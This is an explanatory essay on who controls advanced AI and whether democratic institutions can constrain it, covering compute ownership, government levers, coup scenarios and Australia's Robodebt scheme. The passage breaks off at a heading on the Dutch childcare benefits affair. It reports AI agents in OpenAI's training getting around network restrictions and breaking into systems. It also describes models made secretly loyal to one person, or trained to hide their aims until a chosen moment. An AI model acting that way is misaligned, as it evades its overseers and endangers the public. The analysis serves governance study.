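# Who controls advanced AI: governments, companies, and whether democratic institutions can constrain them

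## What control of AI consists of, and how democracies limit power

A small number of companies, mostly American or Chinese, make the artificial intelligence (AI) that can write, program and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Governments buy it for office work, policing and defence, and some also regulate it. Control of advanced AI concerns who can direct these systems, who can stop them, and whether legislatures, courts, elections and regulators can limit the people who control them.

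Suppose AI systems ran a country's welfare payments, police dispatch, freight and some of its weapons. Somebody would have to give them orders, perhaps a minister, a general or an engineer at the company that trained the model. If that person ordered the systems to stop paying benefits in one district just before an election, who could countermand the order, and would they find out in time? The company could also withdraw the service overnight, and the minister would then need to find somebody who could overrule that decision.

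*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It treats control as always relative to who holds it and at what level, so a ministry can control the rules for a benefit while its supplier controls whether the software runs at all. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and stop what follows while stopping it still makes a difference. It separates technical control (the off switch works) from institutional control (someone has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use it). The first definition suits the question of who gives the orders, while the second suits the question of who can cancel them, which is harder to answer for most AI systems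 today.

### The levers and who holds them

Compute, the processing power that trains and runs AI, comes from specialised chips in data centres. It is a good means of control because a supplier can easily meter it and deny it, as *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. Private companies own most of it. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter and that of all Chinese companies together at just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips and compute they rent abroad. China's share depends a good deal on the measure. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* gives it 15% of the performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025. Epoch AI also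 assigns ownership without strict legal criteria, and some data centres have several owners.

OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, own hardly any of the hardware they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, which is also its competitor. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and Anthropic 1.2 million. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that industry's share of AI supercomputing power rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's fell below 20%. Epoch AI notes that even the "sovereign AI" projects that governments outside the United States sponsor seem to belong mostly to companies.

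Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. Developers of closed models keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, so they can cut a customer off. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that power permanently. How much this matters depends on how far open models trail frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a British and American government test of Kimi K3, whose Chinese developer scheduled its weights for release in July 2026. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. At least in hacking, a model that nobody can recall is well behind the best closed models but still dangerous.

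Governments control model weights only loosely. In January 2025 the Biden administration put export controls on the weights of certain closed models, and the next administration dropped them but kept controls on chips, as *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) recounts.

An AI company's terms of use are the contract conditions that restrict what customers may do with its models. They apply to a ministry as to any other customer, unless the ministry negotiates different ones. A government can respond by refusing to buy, or by buying only on its own conditions. In the United States the most important buyer is the Pentagon, which in early 2026 labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to allow certain military and surveillance uses. Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026), in *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, examined 1,743 federal AI contracts from September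 2023 to March 2026. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts. The contracts' potential value, which is a ceiling and not money spent, was $91.8 billion, and the Defense Department accounted for 98.9% of it. Agencies that pay benefits or run hospitals have very little influence as customers by comparison.

Law can quickly override a contract. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain licences before any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States, could use its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, had no remedy under their contracts. This seems to conflict with the judgement of Rosenbacke and colleagues that at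 most laboratories an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything, since one department's order stopped two models worldwide. But the order came from the executive, the branch of government that carries out the law, and not from a legislature or a court.

A state can enforce its laws by physical force, using police to seal a data centre or an army to seize one. Data centres are large buildings at fixed addresses, and they use enormous amounts of electricity. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of compute at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the consumption of 1.5 million American homes. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) lists cutting a company off from the power grid among a state's options. Only the state where the servers are located can do this, and it may be reluctant to. The company can threaten to move elsewhere, and a government that runs its own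 services on the company's models would harm itself by shutting them down.

### Private and public money

Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, contrasts AI with the internet, which began in 1969 as a US Defense Department project. Federal agencies defined the internet's protocols and universities built its foundations with public money, so private firms that arrived in the 1990s worked within a framework the state had designed. AI companies instead built their own framework, and industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024.

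Private investment in AI in the United States also far exceeds federal spending. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey from a Stanford University institute, puts US federal spending on AI contracts and grants at about $5.9 billion in 2024 and $20.4 billion from 2013 to 2024. US private investment in 2025 alone was $285.9 billion, fourteen times that twelve-year total. European governments committed about $3.7 billion in contracts over the same twelve years, including $1.6 billion from the United Kingdom. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) estimates that the big US technology companies spent roughly $420 billion on AI infrastructure, such as buildings and chips, in 2025.

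China is a partial exception. State-backed investment funds there put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, which is why Stanford HAI warns that private figures understate China's total. Military spending could also narrow the gap in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon asked Congress for $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Working Group, an office that had $225.9 million that year. The request is more than double the total Stanford HAI counted for the federal government over twelve years.

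Money of this kind pays for building AI and for the knowledge gained by building it, but not for legal authority. Kim argues that governments can still set the terms on which AI enters public services, as they did for genetically modified crops in the 1990s. Governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply and who had to show beforehand that a product was safe, without running rival laboratories.

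### The checks on power in a democracy

A check is any person or institution that can block, delay, expose or reverse a decision by someone in power. Democracies have many checks, which work in different ways.

| Check | What it can do | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Remove the people in office | Voters who know what the government has done before they vote, and losers who leave |
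| Statutes | Forbid a use of AI, or allow it on conditions | Legislators who understand the technology, and an executive that carries out the law |
| Budgets | Starve a programme of money | Accounts detailed enough to show what the money buys |
| Courts | Halt an unlawful act and order compensation | Someone with the right to sue, evidence, and a government that obeys the ruling |
| Independent agencies | Inspect, set rules and fine | Technical staff, access to the systems, and heads whom the executive cannot dismiss at will |
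| Federalism | Let individual states legislate when the national government does not | Powers safe from preemption, meaning a national law or order that overrides state law |
| A free press | Expose what officials or companies hide | Documents, sources and protection from reprisal |
| Officials who can refuse | Decline an order, slow it down or report it | Knowledge of what the order is for, and work that cannot go ahead without them |

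Most of these checks depend on others. A newspaper cannot stop anything by itself, but it can give courts evidence and voters a reason to act. An official's refusal is the exception. It needs no procedure and can work within the hour, but it is also the one check that disappears if software does the official's job.

Nearly all of them need information first. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) starts from the fact that presidents, legislatures and courts cannot watch every administrative act. They rely instead on rules, files, reviews and appeals that leave a record someone can check later. With AI, the people checking the record often know less than the people who created it. Segal observes that the leading laboratories understand their technology better than the regulators do, and Kim adds that the laboratories do not fully understand it either.

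Legislators who lack expertise in AI often rely on the industry for it. According to Stanford HAI, the number of witnesses on AI at US congressional hearings rose from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025, and industry's share rose from 13% to 37%, the largest of any group. Company witnesses may well testify accurately, but a committee that learns what a model can do mainly from the firms that sell it is poorly placed to notice what they leave out.

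*Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) takes a more hopeful view, arguing that AI could make government both more capable and more accountable because auditors might examine the reasons that actually drove an automated decision instead of the forms that officials filled in around it. It proposes expanding the record that courts already review to include a dossier on each model and system that a government agency uses. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* cautions that the stable criteria and repeatable checks involved in this sort of transparency also let a later government study, from the inside, exactly how far it can go without being flagged. Both points seem right. A good record helps anyone who can read it, so it matters a great deal whether a court or an auditor outside the executive also has access.

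### Capture

In the classic account of regulatory capture, the economist George Stigler argued that an industry, as a rule, acquires its own regulation and that this regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists the conditions that make capture more likely, all of which are present in AI: rapid innovation, regulators who know less than the firms, and resources held by a few.

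Stigler's account of capture covers companies and the agencies that oversee them. Where governments themselves run AI, the term needs a wider meaning. Capture here means making a public body or system serve a company, a faction or an office-holder instead of the public. A company can do this by lobbying, by supplying the experts, or by becoming so hard to replace that officials stop challenging it. An office-holder can do it without any company's help. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* sketches how agencies can adopt AI-assisted procedures with the good intention of modernising, and how a later executive can inherit those procedures and use them for its own purposes, openly or covertly.

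A remedy for one kind of capture can worsen the other. Giving a president more power over AI companies makes it harder for the companies to dictate terms to the state, but it also gives the president more means to misuse AI. Singh and Reuel object to treating states and AI firms as rivals in a zero-sum contest, since a government can shield a favoured firm from competition law while the firm supplies the government with surveillance. In that arrangement, neither has a reason to check the other, so the task falls to courts, legislatures, the press and voters.

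### Four questions for comparing cases

Four questions let us compare cases as different as a welfare agency's debt notices and a satellite company's decision to cut off service to an army.

1. Who ran the system? The answer may differ from who owned it or who was legally responsible for it.
2. Who could stop it? A power on paper counts for less than one that somebody has used. Rosenbacke and colleagues call a stop authority that nobody has ever exercised or tested "a claim, not a fact".
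3. Which institution acted, if any did?
4. After how long?

The last question is easy to neglect. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of another firm, Hugging Face. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. OpenAI had the authority to stop its agents the whole time. Response time is therefore most fairly measured from the first harm or the first warning, whichever came earlier, until the system stops or someone reverses the decision.

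## Why automation could weaken the checks on rulers and owners

People other than officials can also stop a ruler by refusing to cooperate. Several scholars argue that automation threatens the leverage of everyone a ruler depends on. Their argument has five steps.

1. Nobody rules alone. A government needs soldiers and police to enforce its orders, officials to carry them out, workers to run the economy and taxpayers to fund it all.
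2. People whom a ruler needs can bargain. They can strike, desert, emigrate or hide their income, and rulers have granted schools, pensions and votes partly to keep them cooperating.
3. AI and robots could come to do most of this work.
4. A ruler who can replace people loses less by ignoring them.
5. Elections and rights may remain in law, but the people who hold those rights would have less power to make a ruler respect them.

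The same reasoning applies to company owners, who need employees much as rulers need soldiers. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that capital, skills and labour depend on each other, and that capable AI and humanoid robots would end this dependence. Elites would then have a motive to undo reforms such as public education, and no motive to support a basic income for the workers they had displaced. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome.

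The first two steps have decent historical support. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for work, taxes and military service. In *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a formal model of why capitalism survives its crises, the elite redistributes just enough that revolt is not worth the trouble, so the threat of revolt determines how much it redistributes even though nobody revolts. Because the threat comes and goes, promises the elite makes under pressure can't be relied on later unless it builds them into institutions such as the vote. The paper cites research finding that extensions of the vote in Europe between 1820 and 1938 followed signs of revolutionary threat. The model is not about AI, but it fairly clearly implies that if automated policing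 made revolt hopeless, the elite could redistribute less.

New technology does not always concentrate power. Carvalho mentions the samurai, superb swordsmen who were no match for conscripted peasants with modern rifles. Rifles made Japan's rulers depend on more people than before, because each rifle needed a person to carry it. The argument about AI differs because it concerns machines that replace the person as well as the weapon.

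Automation could weaken these checks even if it doesn't make people poorer. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that in all twelve industrialised economies it examined, a technology that lowered labour's share of national income would raise wages. Workers could therefore grow richer while employers and governments needed them less. The paper warns that this could threaten the stability of democratic governments if workers own little of the capital.

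### Selectorate theory and a worked example

Selectorate theory, set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003), predicts how rulers behave from the number of supporters they need. The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs. It is very roughly half the voters in a fair two-party election and perhaps a few generals in a dictatorship. According to the summary of the theory in *The Veto Variable* (2026), the size of this coalition drives the leader's choice between providing public goods and private ones.

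Suppose a public good, such as clean water, costs 100 and is worth 2 to each of a ruler's supporters. The ruler can please them by providing the water or by giving each a private payment of 2.

| Supporters the ruler needs | Cost of private payments | Cost of the public good | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 100 | Public good |
| 50 | 100 | 100 | Either |
| 5 | 10 | 100 | Private payments |

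The numbers are illustrative, but in general the ruler provides the good when the number of supporters he needs exceeds the good's cost divided by its value to each supporter. A ruler who needs only 5 supporters pays them directly and leaves the city without clean water, even though he is no crueller than one who needs 100.

Automation could also make the public good cheaper. If robots cut the cost of the water from 100 to 8, a ruler with 5 supporters would provide it after all, since paying them off would cost 10. A highly automated autocracy might therefore have excellent water, but it would be less likely to have independent courts, because courts give the ruler's supporters very little that they could not get by asking him.

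The theory also explains why supporters of such a ruler stay loyal. A supporter who defects to a challenger cannot be sure of a place in the new coalition. If the challenger needs 5 people out of a selectorate of 1,000, a defector's chance of being included is about 5 in 1,000, so the ruler can prevent the defection with a modest payment. Rigged elections produce this situation because millions vote but the ruler depends on the support of very few people.

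The weakest step in the argument is from needing fewer workers to needing fewer supporters. In a working democracy, the voting rules determine how many supporters a ruler needs, and replacing soldiers with drones does not change that number. It does change who could refuse to help a ruler stay in office after losing an election. The argument therefore applies mainly where rulers leave because the army would not back them, rather than because they accept that they have lost.

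### Gradual loss without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues describe how citizens could lose influence over the state without anyone trying to take it from them. They look at three contributions citizens make.

One is tax. As AI does more of the work, a government draws more of its revenue from AI profits and has less reason to invest in its citizens' skills. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, give a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that taxes on labour can raise as a share of GDP:

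(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is capital's share of income and ε is an elasticity measuring how strongly the taxable labour base responds to tax. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is about 46% of GDP when capital takes 40% of income, and under 10% when capital takes 90%. In the second case, a government would have to get most of its revenue from sources other than wages.

Governments avoid antagonising the population they recruit police and soldiers from, and individual soldiers can refuse to fire. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons weaken both restraints, and they may let a state stop a protest before it starts.

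Finally, law has always depended on people to write, interpret and apply it. If AI drafts statutes, interprets them and helps to decide cases, people will have less discretion, and the rules may become too complicated for citizens to follow without AI of their own.

States have ordinary reasons to automate. They fear falling behind rivals, AI administration is cheap, and software does not build up a power base of its own. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a relative loss, in which people live well but decide little, from an absolute loss, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The relative loss is much easier to believe, since it requires only that officials keep making choices that each look sensible. It is also hard to test, because the measures the paper proposes, such as AI's share of GDP, could rise a long way without showing whether citizens still get what they vote for.

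### Seizure by a small group

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is about people who seize power deliberately. It assumes AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and describes three ways such AI would make a coup easier.

A leader could staff an institution with AI that is openly loyal to him. In one scenario, a military under pressure from a rival buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority. When the head of state gives an illegal order, the robots sometimes follow it.

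AI systems could also be made secretly loyal to one person without any such public decision. The head of an AI company could have its systems make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, and those models would pass the loyalty on to their successors and eventually to military systems. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until a chosen moment. Forethought concedes that this kind of deception was crude and easy to detect in 2025, but argues that auditors might miss a more sophisticated version if their AI is weaker than that of the company they audit.

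The remaining danger is that a few executives or officials might keep the strongest models to themselves, citing safety or national security, and use them to hack the army's machines or design weapons in secret. The plotters would not need to control the whole army. Of the more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, some needed only a few battalions because other units did not intervene.

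This account depends on more capable AI than the others do, and it is most persuasive when one developer is far ahead. If several developers have similar models, an auditor can use one company's AI to examine another's, and a plotter has to expect resistance from equally capable systems.

### Five gains within existing law

In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that a US president could gain a great deal of power without a coup or superhuman AI. The president could do so with AI that exists now or will within a few years, mostly without breaking the law as courts currently read it. Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota who once worked in the Justice Department's National Security Division, describes five mechanisms.

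- **Emergency powers.** AI helps adversaries attack power grids and banks, which gives presidents more emergencies to declare. The surveillance they set up for one crisis tends to outlast it. More than 40 national emergencies were already in force when he spoke.
- **Perfect enforcement.** Prosecutors and agencies have never had the staff to pursue every violation, and Congress wrote harsh penalties expecting them to let minor cases go. Software that catches every violation would make the law far more severe than Congress intended.
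- **Information dominance.** The First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech, so a president could flood social media with messages tailored to each citizen.
- **The "double black box".** National-security secrecy hides what the government did, and the opacity of AI hides why. In an invented example, a military system answers a probe of the electrical grid with a cyberattack, finishes within three minutes, and the president hears about it at breakfast.
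- **Control of the bureaucracy.** Some judges and scholars hold that the president alone should direct the whole executive branch. No human could supervise nearly three million employees, but a model trained on the president's speeches and orders could check every memo against his likely wishes, including on subjects he has never considered.

Control of the bureaucracy is the most convincing of these, because language models are already good at checking documents against a set of preferences. Perfect enforcement is less convincing, because a president who punished every traffic violation and tax error would enrage his own voters. Selective enforcement, which Forethought also warns of, is more plausible. AI would find everyone's violations, and officials would pursue only those of the president's opponents.

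The threats in the three accounts differ in how easily they can be recognised and challenged. A coup is a distinct event that courts and newspapers can recognise, if they can still operate. Rozenshtein's president issues a series of orders that opponents can challenge, though courts may uphold each one. The gradual loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe has no culprit and no date, so it is hard to know whom to sue or when to become concerned.

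These arguments assume that someone at the top gains the power everyone else loses. Veitch (2025) disputes this in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, arguing that autonomous AI is becoming a form of power that law cannot apply to, and that authoritarian states are as exposed to it as democratic ones. The US order that shut down two Anthropic models in June 2026 counts against this view because it shows that a state can still stop AI whose owner it can reach. Veitch's view fits models with published weights better.

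### Does oil money weaken democracy?

Kulveit and colleagues, Forethought, and Irwin and colleagues all compare a future government funded by AI to a "rentier state", which is funded by payments for a resource such as oil instead of taxes on its citizens. This comparison is the closest the argument comes to being tested, but political scientists disagree about how oil affects politics.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Those that relied more on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income. He found some support for three explanations: low taxes and generous spending reduce demands for a say in government, oil pays for repression, and oil wealth does not bring the education and specialised jobs that usually accompany democracy.

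Comparing one country with another can mislead, because oil producers may have had bad institutions before anybody found oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed countries over time, with data going back to 1800. They found no tendency for countries to become less democratic as they came to rely more on oil and minerals. In many of their tests, greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

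Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, re-examined that analysis and objected that it assumed the relationship between oil wealth and democracy was constant across two centuries. Foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries until the 1970s, when governments began to capture it for themselves. Andersen and Ross found that oil wealth hindered transitions to democracy only after this change.

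This seems the best reading of the evidence, and it suggests that oil harms democracy when the money goes directly to the government. But the comparison is limited, because evidence that oil hinders transitions to democracy shows that it helps autocracies survive, not that it brings down established democracies. Norway was a democracy when it struck oil in 1969 and has remained one.

AI resembles oil because it could produce enormous revenue with few workers, from a small number of sites that a government can guard and tax. But the money may not reach most governments. Companies can shift software profits to low-tax countries, as Irwin and colleagues point out, which they can't do with an oilfield. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares the chip designer Nvidia's "sovereign AI" deals with the way the oil company Aramco gained access to territory: the company supplies the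 infrastructure, and the country supplies land and electricity. A country in that position looks more like an oil producer before the 1970s, and its government would have to worry about depending on a foreign supplier before it had large revenues to misuse. The rentier comparison fits the United States and China best, because the leading companies are there.

In another respect, AI could weaken these checks more than oil does. Oil money can pay soldiers and clerks, but even the richest oil monarchy depends on their willingness to carry out its orders. AI might remove that dependence, along with the need for taxpayers.

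Irwin and colleagues also say that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent oil money on free schooling, health care and many public jobs. But even people who live comfortably can lack the power to remove their rulers, as citizens of both countries have, and that is the loss that matters here.

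### Competition among AI companies

Forethought expects the number of leading developers to shrink, partly because frontier AI has "many of the features of a natural monopoly", a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. Narechania and Sitaraman make the legal and economic case in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*. Training a model costs a great deal but answering one more question costs very little, so a single large supplier seems to have the advantage.

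Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, answer that training costs are small relative to the market. They compare the $1 billion that GPT-5 may have cost to train with the more than $13 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected in 2025. Companies that are behind can also catch up cheaply. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, while the Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending just over $5 million to train a better model released the following year, although that figure excludes the research behind it. Goldstein and Salib cite an estimate that the cost of reaching a given level of performance halves every eight months, which would reduce the cost of a $1 billion model to $125 million in two years. They also doubt that a large user base gives a lasting lead, because developers now improve models mainly by having them practise in virtual environments, which requires good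 engineers more than user data.

They are probably right about the market for models, but they deliberately leave out chips and cloud computing, where ownership is much more concentrated. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) places several layers of the industry closer to a concentrated oligopoly than to full competition. *Up the Stack*, from AI as Normal Technology, adds that AI companies are trying to escape price competition by making it hard for business customers to leave, as sellers of office software have done for decades.

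An AI model six months behind the leading ones may be good enough for most customers' needs, but may come far too late for a country facing a coup. The British and American test of Kimi K3 found a gap of this kind in hacking ability.

Carvalho gives the more basic reply. Only the part of his argument about companies' market power depends on rivals struggling to catch up with them. Mutual dependence breaks down either way, because cheap AI from ten competing suppliers can replace a soldier or a clerk as well as expensive AI from one. Goldstein and Salib themselves describe a future in which AI companies have no monopoly power and thin profit margins but are still immensely powerful. Competition protects a government from its supplier, and perhaps the public from a single company's secret loyalties, but it does not make the government depend on its citizens.

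### Whether voters can act in time

While rulers still need the people, the people have leverage and could vote for limits on AI in the army and the civil service. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) answers worries about gradual disempowerment by noting that humans would keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. *Crisis without Collapse* gives this hope some theoretical support, since its workers make a temporary advantage last by winning the vote. Irwin and colleagues similarly want legislatures to tax AI now, before governments lose the incentive to do so.

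There may be little time to act, however. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by MacAskill and Moorhouse, argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade while human institutions kept their usual pace. At that rate, four decades of progress would fit between two presidential elections. The paper adds that agreements to share power are feasible only before the acceleration begins, while nobody knows who will come out ahead. In a simulation from *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the chance for democratic correction ends around 2027. That date deserves little weight, because it depends on how fast the author assumes AI will displace workers, and the author expects parts of the post to be wrong.

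Limits on rulers also depend on voters wanting them. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority approval for its policies and can pay to shift opinion. A single elite does best by keeping the public almost evenly split, so that a small shift in opinion produces whichever majority it needs next. Cheaper persuasion speeds up this polarization, though competition between elites can reverse the effect. Under this model, a government with the only good persuasion technology would still need majority approval but could win it quite cheaply.

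Even a good law passed in time needs somebody to enforce it later. If only the ruler's systems can enforce it, he can choose whether to obey. So the most useful early laws are probably those that leave some enforcement power with people other than the ruler, such as a legislature with its own technical staff or an army in which several officers must approve an order. These laws would be hard to pass in the United States, where, as Rozenshtein notes, a president can veto limits on his own power.

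### Remedies that centralise power

Preventing a coup by the head of an AI company requires someone with the power to inspect and overrule the company, usually the executive branch of government. In one of Forethought's scenarios, the US government takes this kind of precaution by merging frontier AI development into a single secure project, but the project's director uses it to take over the country. Nationalising AI companies would carry a similar risk.

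Forethought recommends that governments divide the new powers among several people and institutions. Militaries would use AI from several independent companies to develop their systems, no one person would command enough of these systems to stage a coup, and auditors and legislators would have access to the strongest models. It advises against a single national project "unless it's necessary to reduce other risks". This is a large exception, because a government that wanted such a project would say it was necessary, perhaps to stop foreign spies from stealing the weights. Wider access also carries a risk, since each additional user of a model that can find weaknesses in military networks might exploit them.

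Economic remedies have a similar problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if automation leaves people living on state payments, the government gains leverage over its citizens while they lose leverage over the government. The tax that Irwin and colleagues propose on text produced by AI models would raise revenue but would not make anyone harder to replace. Competition policy can also conflict with redistribution. *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* finds that a concentrated AI industry makes broad benefits easier to finance because the state can tax its larger profits. A government that used a monopolist's profits to pay its citizens would have a strong reason to protect the monopolist.

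## Automated benefit debts in Australia and the Netherlands

In the 2010s, two democratic governments used fairly simple software against their own citizens. Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people based on a faulty calculation. In the Netherlands, tax officials ordered tens of thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits, and used a risk-scoring model to help choose whom to investigate. Both countries have independent courts, ombudsmen, a free press and competitive elections, yet each took about five years after the first warnings to stop.

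### How Robodebt turned an average into a debt

Australians on benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and the law sets each payment by what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office records the total each employer paid them over a longer period, often a whole year. From 2015 the Department of Human Services compared the two records. If they differed and the recipient could not explain why, the department spread the employer's total evenly over the period and treated the result as fortnightly income.

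Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and honestly reports no income while on benefits for the second half.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Her real income per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Her averaged income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |

The yearly total is correct, but averaging assigns her A$1,000 of income in each of 13 fortnights when she had none. If her benefit was A$500 a fortnight and an income of A$1,000 would have disqualified her (figures chosen for simplicity), the department would claim back A$6,500. It could add a 10% penalty for failing to report income she did not have in those fortnights.

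The department had matched these records for years before Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported that compliance officers used to examine about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. They contacted the recipient and, if the discrepancy remained, asked the employer for exact pay dates. Under Robodebt the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips five years old, although the department's website had advised people to keep them for six months.

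The department planned 866,857 reviews for the first three financial years, which would have taken the officers 43 years at their old pace. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week. Its staff deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Pilots in 2015 had shown that only about 40% of recipients made contact, so officials had good reason to expect that averaging would decide most cases. By late January 2017 averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online scheme.

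### Warnings that changed nothing

The first warning came in November 2014, before the scheme began, when the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, received internal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*. In February 2015 officials told the social services minister, Scott Morrison, that the plan would need a change in the law, and he told them to develop it on that basis. But the proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary.

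In December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media carried many reports of people with plainly wrong debts, and the national council of welfare organisations explained the averaging error to the government in writing. The Royal Commission concluded that ministers should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme at that point. Instead, ministers continued the scheme and attacked its critics in the media.

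The Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent official who handles complaints against the government, investigated the scheme in early 2017. The Department of Social Services gave him a new legal opinion supporting averaging and at first withheld the 2014 advice. When he pressed for it, officials handed it over but deceived him by claiming that the scheme had since changed. His April 2017 report criticised the technology but accepted that the rules reflected the law, and ministers cited it for years as proof that Robodebt was legal. The Royal Commission thought the officials' explanation made no sense on its face, however, so he could have done more with the information he had.

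Several members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could reconsider individual decisions, set debts aside because an average cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department corrected those debts but kept averaging income for everyone else. An appeal might have led to a ruling the department could not ignore, but it did not appeal. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so other recipients could not learn from them. In 2018 outside solicitors also advised that averaging was unlawful, but the government left their advice in draft.

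### The court cases, the refunds and the officials

Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, took two recipients' cases to the Federal Court in 2019. In the first, *Masterton*, the department recalculated the debt to zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. But because of the case, it also consulted the Solicitor-General, the government's second most senior lawyer, who advised in September that averaging alone could not establish a debt. On 19 November, the government announced that it would stop raising debts from averages alone. It also settled the second case, *Amato*, and on 27 November accepted a court declaration that averaging alone could not establish a debt.

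Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, counts 794,000 unfounded debts against 526,000 people. The Royal Commission reported refunds of A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. Carney treats the A$1.751 billion as including the refunds, which is probably right, because adding the two class-action settlements to it gives the A$2.4 billion that The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) reports as the scheme's cost. Much of that cost was money the government had never been entitled to collect. The 2015 budget package that included the scheme was supposed to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

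Compensation for distress and inconvenience has taken much longer than refunds. A class action begun in November 2019 settled a year later, and its members received about A$112 million in 2022. Services Australia's *Notice of proposed settlement* (2025) explains that some of them appealed after further evidence emerged, arguing that the settlement was unfair. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation, with the rest for legal and administrative costs. The court approved this second settlement in June 2026. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, people who chose a fixed payment should receive it between October 2026 and March 2027, and those who asked for an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028.

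No official has been prosecuted. The Royal Commission existed only because the government changed at the May 2022 election. In July 2023 it referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate but reversed that decision and began in April 2025. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had intentionally misled the Department of Social Services while it was helping to prepare the Cabinet proposal, and Serena Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, who had gone on to become prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions they made to its investigators, which had helped it establish what happened, were inadmissible in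 a criminal trial.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

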